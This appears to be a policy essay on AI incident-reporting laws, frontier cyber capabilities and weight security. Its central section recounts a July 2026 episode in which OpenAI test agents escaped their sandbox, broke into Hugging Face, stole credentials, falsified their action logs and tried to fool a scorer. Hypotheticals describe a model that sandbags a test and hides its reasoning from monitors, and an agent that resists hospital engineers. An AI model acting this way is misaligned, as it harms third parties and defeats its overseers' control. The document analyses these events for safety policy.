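| EU code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Assess risks and reduce them to an acceptable level |
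| NIS2 (EU) | Organisations in important sectors | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption or loss | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then about a month | Security measures |
| CIRCIA (United States) | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Nothing |

BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* is the source for the EU code's deadlines. Cybersecurity laws mostly require reports from organisations whose systems have failed, while the frontier laws require them from the company that made the model. The reporting rules otherwise look similar on paper, and 72 hours is a standard deadline in cybersecurity as well as in New York and Illinois.

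SB 53 also suggests that its drafters saw a difference in purpose. A developer may comply by following federal reporting rules instead, but only if the Office of Emergency Services has approved them. The federal rules must be roughly as strict as the state's, and their purpose must be to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk. CIRCIA would have difficulty meeting the purpose requirement, because Congress wrote it for cyber incidents in general.

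### An outage at a hospital network

Suppose a group of eight hospitals uses an AI agent, built on a frontier model, to manage its servers. One night the agent locks staff out of the patient records and undoes every attempt by the engineers to restore access. The hospitals cancel operations and send ambulances elsewhere for four days until the engineers remove the agent. The outage costs $80 million, but nobody is hurt.

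Most people would call this a loss of control, but the three state laws would not require the model's developer to report it, because no one died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

If a patient died because doctors could not see a record of an allergy, the developer would have to report the incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. But the developer would first have to learn of the death, and these laws do not require the hospital to tell it. The report could be very short. On California's form, the developer gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it was using the model internally. From 2027, the public will see only anonymized totals in an annual report.

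Under CIRCIA, once the rule applies, the duty to report would fall on the hospital group. It could tell CISA which systems failed, for how long and with what effect on patients. A lawyer might dispute whether the duty applies, because the act defines a cyber incident as something that happens "without lawful authority" and the hospitals had given the agent its access. That doubt would not arise if an outsider had hijacked the agent.

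In the EU, the hospitals would report under NIS2 even without an attacker, because the directive covers any event that compromises the availability of data or services. The final report must give the likely root cause, so it would probably name the agent. The model's provider might also have to report. The two-day rule applies only to irreversible disruptions, and a repaired outage arguably isn't one, but the AI Act also counts serious harm to property as a serious incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear.

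Ordinary cybersecurity law does better than the frontier laws in this example, at least in Europe. Under it, a government would learn how much damage the agent did and which hospitals needed help. It would not learn why the agent fought the engineers, or whether the same model had started to behave this way at other customers, because only the developer could find that out. Someone who cares about hospital outages can mostly do without the developer's account if the outage is small, but it is the most valuable information for someone worried about catastrophe. It would be just as valuable to them if the engineers had removed the agent in ten minutes.

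### A model that deceives its testers

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model's hacking skills. The model fails on purpose because it has worked out that a high score would bring tighter restrictions, and it disguises its reasoning from its monitoring software. An engineer discovers this three weeks later. The model hasn't attacked anyone, and no service has failed.

CIRCIA does not cover this case, because no information system has been harmed. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, but these are events that almost disrupted a service or exposed data, so a rigged test would not count. The EU code does not clearly treat the deception as a serious incident, because nobody has been harmed. But it does require the provider to keep assessing the risk of losing control, and a provider that ignored such evidence would struggle to justify concluding that the risk was acceptable.

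Of the laws discussed here, only the three state laws might require an incident report. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. It exempts deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it, so the developer would not have to report the same behavior if it occurred in a test for deception. The hacking test had another purpose, so the exemption should not apply.

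The exception has a good rationale, because developers run many tests designed to make a model lie, and a duty to report every lie would penalise the companies that test most. But it also means the authorities may not hear promptly about results from the tests most likely to reveal a problem. The clause also covers only deception of the developer, so it might not apply to a model that deceived an independent evaluator. And the developer must first conclude that the behaviour shows a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which it has some incentive not to do.

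A finding like this could also reach the government in other ways. It should influence the summaries of risk from internal use, and in California a safety employee could report it to the attorney general if it seemed dangerous enough. A government concerned only with cyberattacks would want to know that a test had understated a model's hacking skills, but it would have much less reason to care that the model had deliberately underperformed. The case for this part of the law therefore depends heavily on taking loss of control seriously.

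### What a shared definition can and cannot establish

The state laws can cover both risks with the same duties because most of the duties concern information. Suppose one developer focuses almost entirely on stopping its models from hacking other companies, and another on keeping its models under control. Both can comply by describing what they do in a framework and following it. The shared definition therefore supports the modest version of the overlap claim, that the same measures appear on both lists. It is not evidence that the risks need the same precautions, because it doesn't prescribe any.

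The history of these laws suggests that legislators also settled for what they could pass. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law.

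A draft of SB 53 analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee required audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law requires none. It also leaves out SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement, which was the measure most specific to loss of control, but keeps the duties that help against ordinary harm as well.

The surviving duties are more than a compromise. Both camps in the Asterisk statement wanted disclosure and whistleblower protection on their merits, because governments know too little about either risk. What is politically acceptable can also change. Less than a year after California settled for a law without audits, Illinois passed one that requires them, with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and many legislators in both parties, according to the Daily Herald.

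The penalties better indicate how much weight legislators gave to catastrophe. Under NIS2, an essential organisation that neglects its security can be fined €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A frontier developer in California risks a fine of $1 million per violation. Fines set with extinction in mind would presumably be much larger. At these levels, conventional harm alone could justify most of the duties, except mainly the deception clause and the reports on internal use.

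### Should the law count deaths and dollars?

A serious objection to damage thresholds is that, when the feared harm is irreversible, the first report could arrive too late for anyone to act on it. A model that copied itself to outside computers and then did nothing would have caused no deaths and almost no damage, but it might already be impossible to bring back under control. Smaller events also matter as warnings. People can learn a great deal from an attack by AI agents, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, even if nobody is hurt.

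The thresholds for harm have little scientific basis. The threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries in an earlier draft of SB 53, and 50 in a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, but it doesn't have to review the thresholds for harm.

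Defenders of the thresholds can answer that the law mostly applies them to possible future harms. A developer has to use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to decide which harms to look for when it writes its framework or assesses a model, before anything goes wrong. A model that can copy itself already matters under this test if the copying could plausibly lead to mass deaths. A number is also easier to apply than a phrase like "serious loss of control". Without some threshold, the authorities might receive a report every time an agent ignored an instruction, and the important reports would be hard to find.

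That answer works well for frameworks and risk assessments, but less well for incident reports, which the law requires only after harm has occurred, except under the deception clause. Legislators could keep the thresholds for frameworks and assessments but require incident reports for a short list of events, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or a model copying itself outside its developer's systems, whether or not anyone was injured. These events should be rare enough that the reports wouldn't overwhelm an agency. In ordinary cybersecurity law, NIS2 already requires reports of incidents that could cause severe disruption as well as those that have. New York may be able to move in this direction without a new statute, since its act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements.

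## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in injured nobody, so the deception clause was probably the only part of California's law that could have made OpenAI report it. The break-in was a cyberattack, but it was also a brief loss of control, because OpenAI did not intend the attack and, having failed to notice it, could not stop it.

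Both companies published accounts, and outside researchers published a third. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both research organisations that study AI risk.

### The test and the early warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents. It could install software only through a shared internal server. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

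ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, which makes those tasks impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

The trouble began in May, two months before the break-in, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for each other on the shared server. On May 26, some of them used the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed around that time. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

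On July 4 the agents were so active that the server went down. OpenAI then discovered the compromise, rebuilt the server, blocked the weakness and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The people in charge of incident response did not yet realise how much the agents had been communicating.

### The break-in

- July 8: Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board.
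- July 10: An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and shares them on the board.
- July 11: Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, the computers that run its live service.
- July 12: Agents gain administrator-level access to part of those systems. Many agents stop running early that day, and the investigators do not know why.
- July 13: Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents.
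- July 16: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- July 17: OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data.
- July 19: An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its research systems.
- July 20: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies connect the cases.
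- July 21: OpenAI announces that its models were responsible.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

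The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They spread from the first machine to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its customers download.

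OpenAI was also a victim. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the shared server. Agents also read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems that day. By then Hugging Face had ended the attack on its own systems, but OpenAI still did not know that its agents had carried it out.

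### What the agents were trying to do

At first OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were instead trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way. Hundreds of them attacked another company to get around this check. OpenAI had not implemented it, so the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting their answers.

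The evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. The investigators had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI's explanation is fairly close to the investigators', since both describe agents trying to cheat on a test.

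How the agents acted after recognising a limit matters more for the debate about catastrophe. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but most carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, but no agent alerted one.

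Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small faked entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and rarely wrote about hiding from people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

These findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the research model themselves, and they did not study how its behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other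 circumstances.

### What any intrusion would have called for

When Hugging Face first responded, it did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it. Most of what it did would have been the same if the intruders had been human, and so would part of OpenAI's response:

- Hugging Face removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding its own compromised systems.
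- Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace theirs as a precaution.
- Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and promised to contact any customers affected. OpenAI began notifying other services where the agents had used people's accounts.
- Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses that had let the agents in. OpenAI reported the flaws in its shared server to JFrog, the company that makes the software, and restricted its research systems' access to the internet.
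- Both companies hired outside security specialists.

The risk of cyberattacks is enough to justify all of these steps. The speed of the attack affected the choice of tools more than the steps. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters, which are meant to guard against cyberattacks, blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers.

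### What OpenAI did because the intruder was its own model

Investigators of an ordinary intrusion can usually reconstruct what the attacker did but have to guess why. OpenAI could read the agents' reasoning and examine how the models had been trained. It reviewed millions of earlier runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to copy the original, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding.

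OpenAI also stopped several kinds of work in July:

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | End |
|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | Some tests, while it investigated and repaired the shared server | July 7 |
| July 19–20 | ExploitGym, across its research systems | No date given |
| By July 23 | All work using the research model's family, with one more version found and shut down on July 29 | No date given |
| July 25 | All training and use of the research model and of models derived from it | No date given |

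The first stop lasted about two days, and OpenAI ended it without understanding why the agents had attacked the server. The later stops were open-ended but applied to only one test and one family of models. Cyber risk alone justifies shutting down the model that carried out the attack, just as any company would disconnect a machine that was attacking other computers. Stopping the models derived from it was a different kind of precaution, because it makes most sense if a tendency to break rules can pass from one model to the next.

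In its longer-term plan, OpenAI also treats the models' behaviour as a problem in its own right. It wants automated monitors to read the reasoning of every model that has access to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff called to a severe alert are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The plan calls for thresholds in training that determine whether OpenAI contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the run or fixes it before the next one.

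A stricter approach would require the developer to make a safety case before starting or continuing a training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe. OpenAI's plan does not require one, and a run continues until a monitor or an employee finds a reason to stop it.

The restart on July 7 shows why a safety case could matter. OpenAI had blocked the known weakness, which would normally be a reasonable basis for resuming work, but the agents were back on the internet the next day. A safety case would also have had to explain why the agents kept attacking the server and what would stop them if they found another weakness. However, people who did not know about the message board might have written a safety case that supported the same restart.

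A government worried only about cyberattacks could reasonably require safety cases for tests like ExploitGym, where a developer removes safeguards from a model that is good at hacking. Extending the requirement to every large training run would cost much more, and whether that is justified would depend partly on the chance of catastrophe.

### Would better security have prevented the harm?

There is a strong argument that the break-in was mainly a security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, also pointed to gaps in the company's monitoring and governance. OpenAI staff could have stopped the tests on June 27. The company could also have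 separated the agents more carefully, since many of them shared a server and, until July, a credential. Hugging Face's systems also had weaknesses, and some of its users had left their credentials exposed.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

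The argument is less reassuring about the next incident. OpenAI fixed its server in early July, but the agents found another way through it within two days. Hugging Face had a professional security team and still took days to lock the agents out. OpenAI proposes using several independent layers of protection, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. This is also standard advice against human attackers, but few companies have to defend against thousands of AI agents that they run themselves and that can work without rest.

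### Is there a tendency that security cannot remove?

On the other interpretation, the real problem was that the agents tried to break in at all, and poor security affected only how far they got. Several facts support this. The agents began misusing the shared server in May, during training on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet and needed files it could not reach. A second unreleased model broke into OpenAI's systems on July 19, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product, took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

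Other developers' agents have behaved similarly. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents vary in seriousness, and the count alone doesn't show how common such behaviour is, because it leaves out the agents that behaved well. Still, the incidents make it hard to blame the whole problem on one company's badly configured server.

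It is much less clear whether the tendency grows as systems become more capable. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more frequent during one training run, but that run mistakenly rewarded some of the behaviour, so the increase may reflect what the model was taught. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had a harder task or more time to reason. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but took a much larger part in the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, which may explain more of the difference than ability does. The comparison is rough because OpenAI has not published how many agents of each kind it launched.

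If training produced the tendency, better training may reduce it. In early experiments, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. As a rough estimate, a 100-fold reduction would have cut the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face to seven. That would be a large improvement, but a single agent found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

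The two interpretations are therefore compatible. Better security would probably have prevented this break-in, and the agents were already willing to break rules before it happened. The evidence suggests that security has to improve as models do, even if their willingness to break rules stays the same, because a more capable agent is more likely to succeed on the rare occasions when it tries. It does not show that this willingness is permanent or that it always increases with capability.

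### The limits of what a recoverable incident can show

Hugging Face revoked credentials and OpenAI shut down the model, and these ordinary measures ended the attack. The agents did little to prevent this. When some of them noticed that they had lost access, they told the other agents or decided to wait. Earlier, some agents had agreed to ruin their own chances on the test to gather information for the group. Nothing in the published transcripts suggests that the agents wanted to survive or gain power for its own sake.

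The quick recovery is only weak evidence that a future system would be as easy to stop. The agents were trying to pass a test and had reason to resist being shut down only if it interfered with that. A system with a longer-lasting goal would have more reason to resist. The investigators did not test whether these agents would have accepted more serious harm in pursuit of their goal. One break-in is also far too little to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The quick recovery does not show that the probability is low, since the agents took only a few days to get into systems that their developer and another company were both trying to protect.

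The incident is more informative about whether people learn from smaller failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. OpenAI had two months of increasingly serious warnings but made major changes only after its agents had attacked another company. It then published a detailed account that other developers can learn from. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. She could be right if later systems learn to conceal their plans from people. The July agents tried hard to deceive an automated scorer, but they left their reasoning where investigators could read it, and most of what anyone knows about their motives comes from that reasoning.

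## Limiting who can use or copy the most capable models

Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. No rule about customers could have stopped that model. Yet many proposals for safer AI limit who can get hold of a model, for example by releasing it in stages, protecting its weights from theft, or not publishing the weights. These measures are a natural defence against human attackers, but they are less obviously useful against a model that its own developer cannot control.

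### Releasing a model to defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this to the model's hacking skills. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

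The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time in AISI's hardest short hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

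The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. That is still a good reason for caution, since many schools, hospitals and small companies have such networks.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In October 2026 it opened a larger programme in which security professionals can apply for three levels of access.

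OpenAI set different limits for different functions of the same model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, one of its upcoming models, had reached the "Critical" level in its internal safety rules. By September 1 it had decided that Astra had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

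Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the test material was in the model's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in Chrome's software. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment by experts, Astra broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

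Ordinary customers get a version of Astra that is meant to refuse advanced hacking requests. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

The argument for giving defenders access first is that a model that finds a flaw is equally useful to someone who wants to repair it and someone who wants to exploit it, so it matters who finds the flaw first. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further the more computing power it was allowed to use. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), inferred that defenders have to spend more on discovering flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Early access lets defenders start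 that spending before attackers can use the model.

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the people who maintain that software can repair 200 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, 200 flaws are still open, and if they get it after five, none are. Each month of delay up to the fifth therefore leaves attackers 200 fewer flaws, and further delay helps little unless new software keeps adding flaws.

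Staged release also has drawbacks. The defenders who get access first are mostly large organisations, and a small hospital has to hope that they repair the software it uses. Safeguards on the public version can also hinder defence, as Hugging Face found when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on it. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate security work. These drawbacks are modest if the restriction lasts a few months. Cyber risk alone therefore justifies giving defenders a head start, but it would be a poor reason to keep a model from the public permanently.

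### Danger inside the developer's own systems

Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before the company announced that the public would not get access. Anthropic's risk report on the model considers six ways the model might cause a catastrophe by acting on its own, none of which requires customers to have access. It might undermine safety research, either broadly or at chosen points, hide weaknesses in code, or corrupt the training data of later models. It might also copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission.

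By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it may also have replaced the versions that behaved worst. Nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic reported involved earlier internal versions, according to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In one training episode, the model worked out how to hide its actions from the system grading it. Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved but could not say that reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared. Limiting sales could not have reduced the risk from those earlier versions. Checking a model before staff can use it widely might, and Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview.

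OpenAI now treats misuse by customers and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers, and says the second exists during development as well. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the extra safety work on Astra was meant to address both. During development, OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). These precautions were much more expensive than a list of approved customers, and OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

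OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face attack. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same test, in a simulation that offered tempting ways to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after forbidden systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in situations nobody has anticipated.

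After the Hugging Face attack, anyone who worries about cyberattacks has reason to want skilled hacking models isolated during development. The chance of catastrophe is a reason to also isolate models that do much of a company's research, even if they have no special talent for hacking. A model that secretly sabotaged safety experiments would not set off alarms designed to detect intruders, and might do no conventional harm for years. People have reason to look for that kind of sabotage mainly if they take loss of control seriously.

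Evidence about one danger can still change estimates of the other. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents in which models misbehaved during hacking tests. It discussed the change in its August 2026 risk report.

### Protecting weights from theft

Staged release works only as long as nobody steals the model. A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4, and can run the model for a fraction of a cent per thousand words or so.

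RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the standard work on preventing the theft of model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 methods of attack, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It also defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
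| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, software updates, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption in transit, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and insiders | Access through software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
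| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Companies have ordinary business reasons to adopt the lower security levels in this table. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that any technology company should follow. SL3 protects an asset worth many millions from criminals, competitors and disgruntled employees. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies.

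It is less certain that companies would choose to pay for SL4. A developer can lose customers if a competitor steals its model, but it may lose almost nothing if a foreign intelligence service uses the model in secret, even to attack power grids. Gekker and colleagues make this point about SL5, where each extra layer costs more than the last and most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could gain from more spending, but the argument is familiar from economics and does not depend on their authority.

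### What could justify the highest level?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A task force that includes security staff from AI companies has since drafted requirements for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend. To keep such an attacker out, a company would hold its most important weights in sealed-off parts of a network that has no connection to the outside world. Only approved code could run there. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

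Thiergart and colleagues have these sacrifices in mind for a model at a company that is close to fully automating AI research. The same sacrifices would be hard to defend as protection for a chatbot, but this model's main value would come from the research it did inside the company. A state that stole it could start improving its own systems at the same speed.

Some people object to that theft because they care about national advantage. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a national sprint towards SL5 to protect the country's strategic position. Others fear that a second runaway research programme, perhaps with weaker safety rules, would raise the chance of catastrophe. Military and economic rivalry might therefore justify SL5 even for people who aren't worried about catastrophe, but ordinary cyberattacks probably would not.

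SL5 may also give some protection against the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and note that much of what stops a state from stealing a model would also stop the model from copying itself out. A cap on outgoing data is the clearest example. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the connection carries at most one megabyte per second, copying them out takes 23 days, which leaves time for someone to notice. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought the caps would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would badly disrupt it and achieve little.

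A misaligned model on a sealed network could still sabotage research inside the company, and the first draft of the standard has no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. Sealing off the weights also wouldn't stop employees from giving away the ideas behind them, some of which could leak in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. Guarding the weights is still worthwhile, because a rival that learned those ideas would need a great deal of computing power and data to train its own model.

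### The dispute over open weights

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, give away the weights that SL5 is supposed to protect. This openness also helps defenders. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, noted in a report on open weights that a hospital or bank can use an open model without sending confidential records to another company. Hugging Face could analyse the July attack with GLM-5.2 because no provider could block the work. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the work of AISI's own transparency team as an example.

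Openness also increases competition. A provider cannot withdraw or alter a model that its customers have already downloaded, and open models are often much cheaper. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both solved reliably, and put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek. Competition also improves security if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a concentrated market leaves many products exposed to the same flaw.

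The main argument against open weights is that nobody can take them back. A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, add a new filter or shut the model down. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this to other people's copies. Users can also undo much of the training that teaches a model to refuse. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant gaps in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice address these risks.

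The argument is a little weaker for very large models. As NTIA observed, these are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take a copy down has some chance of working. Such a demand could hinder a criminal group that has to rent its computers, but it would be little use against a government with its own data centres.

### How far open models are behind

Both sides of this dispute need to know how soon an open model will match one that a company has held back. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI is less confident in the network result because it used only a few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from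 the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind in general ability too.

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, is better than GLM-5.2 at hacking but still well below the leading closed models. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) reported that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome in the test, while the best closed models did so for about half of the flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

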